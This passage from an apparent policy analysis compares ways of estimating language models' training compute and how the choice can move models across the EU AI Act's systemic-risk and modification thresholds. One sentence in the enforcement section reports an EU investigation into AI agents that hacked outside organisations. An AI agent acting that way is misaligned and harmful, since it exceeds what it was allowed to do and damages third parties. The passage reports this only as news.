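| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | 9 trillion | 460,000 | 1.73 × 10^23 | 6.55 × 10^23 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.08 × 10^24 | 2.9 | Yes |
| EngGPT2 | 3 billion | own total | 250,000 (A100) | 5.7 × 10^22 | 1.12 × 10^23 | 2.0 | Yes |
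| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 5.0 million | 4.08 × 10^24 | 7.12 × 10^24 | 1.7 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.38 million | 2.24 × 10^24 | 3.39 × 10^24 | 1.5 | No |
| Neurograf v1, all five | 0.16 to 6 billion | own total | 5,682 | 9.06 × 10^21 | 8.09 × 10^21 | 0.9 | No |

The ratio is 40% divided by the average utilisation that the operations imply, so it exceeds 1.86 whenever that average is below 21.5%. Replacing 40% with the European Commission's 50% raises the cut-off to 26.9%. Both Llama 4 models then exceed the 1.86 limit as well, since their implied utilisations are 23% and 26%. With 30%, only Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B exceed it.

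Better operation counts don't close the gap for those two. NVIDIA counts 4.74 × 10^14 FLOP for each 8,192-token input to Llama 3.1 8B. Over 15 trillion tokens, that comes to 8.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth more than the simple formula gives, but the ratio is still 2.4. NVIDIA's count is also on the high side, because it includes attention to later tokens.

Rounding parameter counts can also widen a gap. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the simple formula to a list of open models using their advertised sizes. Its estimate of 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3.2 3B is close to the figure above, but its estimate of 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for Llama 3.2 1B is nearly a fifth below the result for the exact 1.23 billion parameters.

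### Model size

Among Meta's Llama 3 models, the smaller ones have larger gaps. Epoch AI expected the opposite in 2022, when it advised assuming higher utilisation for small models because they can fit into one chip's memory and need less communication.

The Neurograf models show that both effects exist. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, used only about an eighth of the chips' peak speed, and utilisation was highest in the middle of the family. The 6-billion-parameter model processed about 45,000 tokens per second on four H100s, so its utilisation by the simple formula was

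6 × 6 × 10^9 × 45,000 / (4 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 41%

Llama 3.1 8B is slightly larger, and its published hours imply only 14%. Model size can't account for that difference. Four chips need far less communication than a large cluster, which probably explains part of it. The rest may come from what Meta counted as training time.

### Number format

Meta says it trained Llama 4 with 8-bit numbers for efficiency and reached 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on Behemoth, the largest model in the series. That is 39% of the H100's 16-bit peak but only 20% of its 8-bit peak. A default utilization of 40% is therefore about right for Behemoth when applied to the 16-bit peak, but too high by a factor of two when applied to the 8-bit peak, as it was for DeepSeek-V3.

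If Scout also used 8-bit numbers and an estimator chose the peak to match, the result would be

5.0 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 1.42 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.5 times the simple formula's figure and above the EU's 10^25 threshold. Using the 8-bit peak for Maverick gives 6.8 × 10^24, a ratio of 3.0. With the 16-bit peak, the Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-V3 have ratios between 1.2 and 1.7. Choosing the 8-bit peak therefore widens the gap, but there is no sign that training with 8-bit numbers does so.

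### What the GPU-hours cover

The Llama 4 card describes its GPU-hours as pre-training, while the Llama 3 cards describe theirs more broadly as training. This may be one reason the Llama 4 ratios are lower, though the Llama 4 models are also larger.

All these cards list the hours in a table of energy use and greenhouse gas emissions. Such a table should include time spent on restarts, idle chips and trial runs, since they all use electricity. Meta doesn't say that it included this time, but the table's purpose makes it plausible, and including it would widen the gap.

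Other developers differ in what they count as training compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 25,000 GPU-hours for its main training phase on 974 billion tokens, and its totals exclude tests, discarded runs and retries. But the 4,977 hours it reports for its long-input stage are allocated cluster time, including start-up and recovery. Applying the same utilisation figure to both entries would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

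The excluded work can use more compute than the work that counts. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that all the computing jobs connected with its synthetic training data took 16,044 GPU-hours, of which only 6,145 went into producing the final data and the rest were exploratory. An outsider who had only the total would overestimate the compute for final production by a factor of 2.6, even with the correct utilisation. The paper itself assumes 20% utilisation because MFU was not tracked for every job.

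Reinforcement learning makes the hours harder still to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion pre-training tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple formula. The developer, Reflection, then ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks. If all the chips were in use throughout, that is 7.1 million GPU-hours. Taking about 2.24 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the peak speed implied for the related B200, gives

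- at 40% utilisation: 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP
- at 5% utilisation: 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The lower figure is more realistic for a stage that is mostly text generation, but nobody has established a standard value for this kind of work. The existing comparisons provide little information about models that get much of their training this way.

### Who publishes enough to compare

A full comparison needs a model's active parameters, training tokens, GPU-hours and measured utilisation, but few developers publish all four. Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open models or groups of models against 24 disclosure criteria in *What Carries Forward?*. The criterion for the amount of training data was met by 37 entries, the one for final training compute by only two, and the one for development time also by two.

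The criteria are strict, and some of the entries that failed did give GPU-hours or a compute budget, but without enough explanation. Still, the cases here fit the pattern that inputs for the simple formula are easy to find while usable hardware figures are scarce.

Disclosure isn't clearly improving. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that compute disclosures disappeared ten times and appeared six times. DeepSeek's overall score fell from 6 to 3 across its six entries, which is consistent with DeepSeek publishing pre-training GPU-hours for V3 but not for V4-Pro.

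The models that can be compared may be unusual, which could bias the gap in either direction. A team that measures and publishes its MFU has probably worked on efficiency, so an assumed MFU of 40% is closer to the truth for its model than for others. A company that publishes GPU-hours for emissions reporting may include a lot of time when the GPUs weren't training, which widens the gap. The median spread of the 11 entries with a ratio in this section is 1.6, and four exceed 1.86. Meta developed seven of the 11, so its accounting affects any average of them.

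The audit also covers only models with downloadable weights or open training resources. Developers of closed models, which include many of the most advanced, usually publish even less about training, so no public comparison can show how large the gap is for those models.

### Estimating compute from outside

A 2026 experiment tested whether an observer could estimate training compute without the developer's figures. The observer had no access to the training code, but saw how much power two of NVIDIA's older V100 chips drew, how busy their memory was and how much data passed between them.

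The researcher ran small language models on random tokens in 88 configurations, ten times each. The true operation count came from software that recorded the size of every matrix multiplication. The researcher calibrated the estimator on two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 200 random splits.

| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Linear formula, all three signals | 15.1% |
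| Linear formula, power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network, all three signals | 10.4% |

These errors compare well with the gaps between the standard methods, and the typical error is well under 30%. The method also avoids the circularity of MFU, because its calibration uses known workloads instead of the operation count of the run being investigated.

The researcher then tried to distort the estimates with tricks such as unusual model designs, much larger batches of text and limits on the chips' power. The strongest trick raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single case understated compute by 41%, well outside the EU margin. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on runs without these tricks but the most vulnerable to them. Three six-second pauses also made the monitoring software record one training job as four, which would matter for a threshold that applies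 to total compute.

The experiments used two chips, so the results may not hold for a cluster of thousands. The researcher also kept only configurations that had the chips busy at least 80% of the time, and devised both the attacks and the defences, so a determined developer might do better. All the runs used 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit operation presumably takes less energy, so an observer who didn't know the number format could mistake a large 8-bit run for a smaller 16-bit one.

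## When the choice of method changes a model's legal class

The choice of estimation method can change a model's legal class only if a threshold lies between its lowest and highest estimates. The table applies this condition to the main cases. In most rows, the low figure is 6 × active parameters × tokens, and the high figure is the hardware-based estimate at the European Commission's assumed 50% utilisation. The exceptions are EngGPT2, whose low figure is its developer's measured total, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose high figure is the highest operation-count estimate because it has no published GPU-hours.

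| Model | Low (FLOP) | High (FLOP) | Spread | Nearest threshold | Between the two? | Spread within 1.86? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.79 × 10^25 | 5.49 × 10^25 | 1.45 | 10^26 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.70 × 10^24 | 1.24 × 10^25 | 1.27 | 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Apertus 70B | 6.35 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^25 | 1.68 | 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.35 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.96 | 10^25 | Yes | No |
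| DeepSeek-V3, 16-bit peak | 3.29 × 10^24 | 4.96 × 10^24 | 1.51 | 10^25 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit peak | 3.29 × 10^24 | 9.93 × 10^24 | 3.0 | 10^25 | No | No |
| Phi-3 Mini | 7.5 × 10^22 | 1.53 × 10^23 | 2.0 | 10^23 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.6 × 10^22 | 6.59 × 10^23 | 9.9 | 10^23 | Yes | No |
| EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.5 | 10^23 | Yes | No |

A threshold lies between the lowest and highest estimates for six of the eight models. That share isn't typical, because most of these models were included because they are close to a threshold.

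For five of the six models, the lower figure is probably closer to the compute of the model's own training run, and the higher one comes from assuming 50% utilisation when the chips achieved much less. Developers have little reason to use the higher figure, because they would take on legal duties that don't apply to them. The higher figure is more likely to mislead outsiders, such as a regulator screening models or a company that modifies one.

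DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the exception. The fuller count is the better guide and puts the model above the threshold. Yet the model's spread of 1.27 is too small to cause concern.

### How many models are close to 10^25

If a model's highest estimate is S times its lowest, the choice of method can change its legal class only when the lowest estimate is between 10^25 / S and 10^25. When S is 1.4, the average gap between the methods in the 23-model comparison, that range starts at 7.1 × 10^24. When S is 1.86, it starts at 5.4 × 10^24.

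Of the models mentioned so far, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen-2.5 72B (7.9 × 10^24 FLOP) are probably within a factor of 1.3 of the threshold. Widening the range to a factor of 2 adds Llama 3.1 70B and both versions of Apertus 70B.

Epoch AI's database is too imprecise to count models reliably in such narrow bands, since even a value labelled "Confident" can be off by a factor of three. Epoch AI lists 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but can't confidently rule out being above it, which gives a rough idea of how many are in doubt.

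A rough calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their results ranged from 25 to 2,007. Take the lowest figure, and suppose that those 25 models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^26, with models just below the threshold equally common. Then the number near the threshold, counting both sides, is

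- within a factor of 1.3: 25 × 2 × log10(1.3) ≈ 6 models
- within a factor of 2: 25 × 2 × log10(2) ≈ 15 models

The real numbers are probably higher, because 25 is the bottom of the range and smaller models are more common than larger ones. With 100 models above the threshold, the same calculation gives 23 and 60.

### Actual compute or a careful estimate

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in the systemic-risk class, when the computation "used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The official wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, includes no margin and doesn't mention estimates. If a developer documented an estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP but actually used 1.05 × 10^25, the law could be read as applying the threshold to either figure.

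On the stricter reading, the model is in the systemic-risk class whatever the developer calculated. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the threshold "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". Only the second condition, about future compute, depends on what the developer knows. According to the European Commission, the duties apply from the moment a model meets the threshold condition, even if the developer failed to notify it. The 30% margin comes from non-binding guidelines, so it can't raise a threshold set in the Act.

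On the more lenient reading, a documented estimate below the threshold is enough until someone challenges it. Nobody can observe training compute exactly. Erben and colleagues stress that both methods only approximate it, so they advise regulators to consider a margin of error. The Commission's instructions for the planning stage also make notification depend on the "estimated value", so a developer that followed them could argue that it did what the enforcer asked.

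The stricter reading is more convincing about the model's class, since an honest estimate within the margin doesn't keep a model out of the class once better figures show that it exceeded 10^25. The lenient reading is more convincing about the penalty, because Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. Such an estimate is therefore a good defence against a fine, but the defence is weaker if the developer used a method outside its stated range, such as by applying the simple formula to a mixture-of-experts model.

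In practice, an estimate below the threshold gets little scrutiny, because developers have to send the Commission their estimate only if it reaches the threshold. The Commission sees a lower estimate only if its AI Office, which supervises these models, asks for it.

Open-source developers may have even fewer records. If they meet the licensing conditions and their model is below the systemic-risk threshold, they don't have to prepare the technical documentation in which other developers record training compute. A low estimate can therefore remove the duty to keep the record needed to check it. The guidelines still call for these developers to document how they made the estimate, and the AI Office can ask for it.

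### Designation and rebuttal

Staying below 10^25 doesn't guarantee that a model escapes the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can designate a model with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Training compute still affects when the duties begin:

| Situation | When the duties begin | Fine for failing to notify? |
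|---|---|---|
| The model exceeded 10^25 and the developer didn't notify | When the model crossed the threshold | Possible |
| The Commission designates a model below 10^25 for its capabilities or impact | When the developer learns of the decision | No |

A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 can also argue that it isn't among the most advanced and should be removed from the class. The developer has to supply the evidence, and the duties continue while the Commission considers it. One factor is how far the model exceeds the threshold, so whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro is estimated at 1.05 × 10^25 or 1.24 × 10^25 could matter even though both are above it.

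### Enforcement and the threshold in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Apertus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are recent enough for these powers to apply now, but Meta has until August 2027 to bring Llama 3.1 into compliance.

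Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, so the Office must already have had a view on who they were.

The enforcement cases that have drawn attention concern models' behaviour, so they are unlikely to settle how accurate a compute estimate has to be. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents.

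The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text as of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments to the Act. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without new legislation. Bertuzzi reported that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. Every model in the table that may or may not exceed 10^25 would then be clearly below the threshold. But the same doubts would arise for models near 10^26, and outsiders have less information about most of those.

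Erben and colleagues also discuss setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Every developer's position relative to the threshold would then depend on the estimate for a single model. If estimates for the largest run ranged from 5 × 10^26 to 9.3 × 10^26, a spread of 1.86, the threshold could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 9.3 × 10^25.

### Companies that modify a model

Under the one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model, the spread enters twice, once for the modification and once for the original.

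Suppose a company trains Llama 3.1 70B on another 4 trillion tokens. Meta used about 15 trillion, so the true ratio is about 4 / 15 ≈ 0.27, and the company stays below one-third. At Meta's average speed of 595 tokens per second per GPU, the extra training takes 1.87 million GPU-hours. The two methods give

- simple formula: 6 × 70.6 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^12 ≈ 1.69 × 10^24 FLOP
- GPU-hours at 50%: 1.87 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.50 ≈ 3.33 × 10^24 FLOP

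| Method for the modification | Method for the original | Ratio | Above one-third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | Simple formula | 0.27 | No |
| GPU-hours at 50% | GPU-hours at 50% | 0.27 | No |
| GPU-hours at 50% | Simple formula | 0.52 | Yes |
| Simple formula | GPU-hours at 50% | 0.14 | No |

The highest ratio is about 3.8 times the lowest, which is the square of the 1.96 spread. Mixing methods can also make a large enough modification appear too small. With 6 trillion extra tokens, the true ratio is 0.40, but the combination in the last row gives 0.20.

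Measuring both runs in GPU-hours works here only because the example assumes they train at the same speed. If the company's chips ran twice as fast as Meta's, the company would need half the hours, and the hardware-based ratio would fall to 0.13 for the same amount of training. Counting operations for both runs avoids this problem.

Sometimes the company can neither find out the original's compute nor estimate it. The European Commission then replaces the one-third limit with a fixed amount that depends on the original's class:

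- original with systemic risk: a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- any other general-purpose original: a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

For an original model close to 10^25 FLOP, the class therefore changes the limit by a factor of 100. A company that uses 10^23 FLOP to modify the model becomes a provider if the original was just below the threshold, but not if it was just above. A company that exceeds the limit for a systemic-risk model has heavier duties, because it must notify the Commission and manage the modified model's systemic risks. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third limit at present.

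### Reporting both methods

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare their geometric mean with the threshold. If the lower estimate is a and the higher is 1.4 × a, the average gap, the geometric mean is

√(a × 1.4 × a) ≈ 1.18 × a

The average is then within about 18% of both estimates, but this doesn't make it more accurate. If the lower estimate is exactly right, averaging adds an 18% error. The study's main text specifies the geometric mean, while its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower. The table shows both, using the low and high figures from the first table.

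| Model | Geometric mean (FLOP) | Harmonic mean (FLOP) | Likely total (FLOP) | Within the 30% margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^24 | about 7 × 10^24 | Both |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit peak | 5.7 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 | Harmonic only |
| Llama 3.2 1B, own training | 2.1 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.8 × 10^23 | Neither |

Averaging the two estimates puts Llama 3.1 70B on the correct side of its threshold but Llama 3.2 1B on the wrong side. Averaging works only when both estimates are reasonable.

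Regulators could instead look at the gap between the two estimates. Erben and colleagues give a more than tenfold difference as an example of an implausible gap. The estimates for Llama 3.2 1B differ by a factor of 9.9, just under that limit. A limit of 1.86 would fit the EU margin better.

Reporting an operation count takes developers moderate effort, since they track their computing closely anyway. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the count reveals the model's size and the amount of training data.

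### Requiring measured utilisation

Requiring developers to use the average utilisation they measured would remove the largest source of error in most of these cases. For example, Meta could no longer apply a utilisation figure from the 405B model to the 70B model, and no developer could use 50% for a run that averaged 25%.

The rule would require good records over the whole run. Erben and colleagues note that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, which would make a separate log for each GPU unwieldy. They suggest accepting the average number of GPUs in use, their average utilisation and the total running time.

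Utilisation can't be measured before training, when a developer may already have to notify regulators, so early estimates would still need an assumed value. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) also depends on the developer's own operation count, so regulators would still need readings from the chips' counters for an independent check.

### Fixing one formula

Requiring everyone to use 6 × active parameters × tokens would remove the spread completely. This would take little effort, and anyone with the two inputs could check the result.

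But the number would be consistently wrong for some models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be officially below 10^25, and the compute used to generate synthetic data would no longer count for any model. Developers could then move work into whatever the formula ignores. Erben and colleagues warn that any fixed definition encourages designs that meet the definition while avoiding its purpose.

New kinds of models would also need new formulas. Erben and colleagues suggest a factor as low as 0.16, instead of 6, for models that replace most multiplications with simpler operations. They derive this factor from energy savings, but the legal threshold counts operations, so a regulator that adopted it would not be measuring the quantity the threshold uses.

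A more detailed formula could include attention and the missing stages, but developers would have to disclose more, and the regulator would have to keep the formula up to date.

### Whether the errors matter

Erben and colleagues also argue that errors of this size are tolerable, because compute thresholds work on the scale of orders of magnitude. In their example, a large overestimate puts a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 4 × 10^25. Both figures are above the EU threshold, so the model's legal class doesn't change.

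The same doubling would raise the estimate for Llama 3.1 70B from 6.35 × 10^24 to 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold. The argument holds for most models but not for those near a threshold, where the legal duties change all at once. It does show that extra precision has limited value for safety, since a model trained with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 9.7 × 10^24.

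The proposed 20% allowance has a similar weakness. It would let developers leave operations out of detailed tracking if these make up less than 20% of the total. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the operations beyond the simple formula account for 8% to 22% of the total. If a developer read the allowance as permission to omit these operations from the total, the model could drop below the threshold.

A cheaper approach would be to ask for more evidence only near the line. If an estimate is accurate to within 30%, the true total can exceed 10^25 only if the estimate is above

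10^25 / 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The Commission could ask developers with estimates between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 to submit a full operation count and their measured training speed. This request would cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but not Apertus 70B or the great majority of smaller models.
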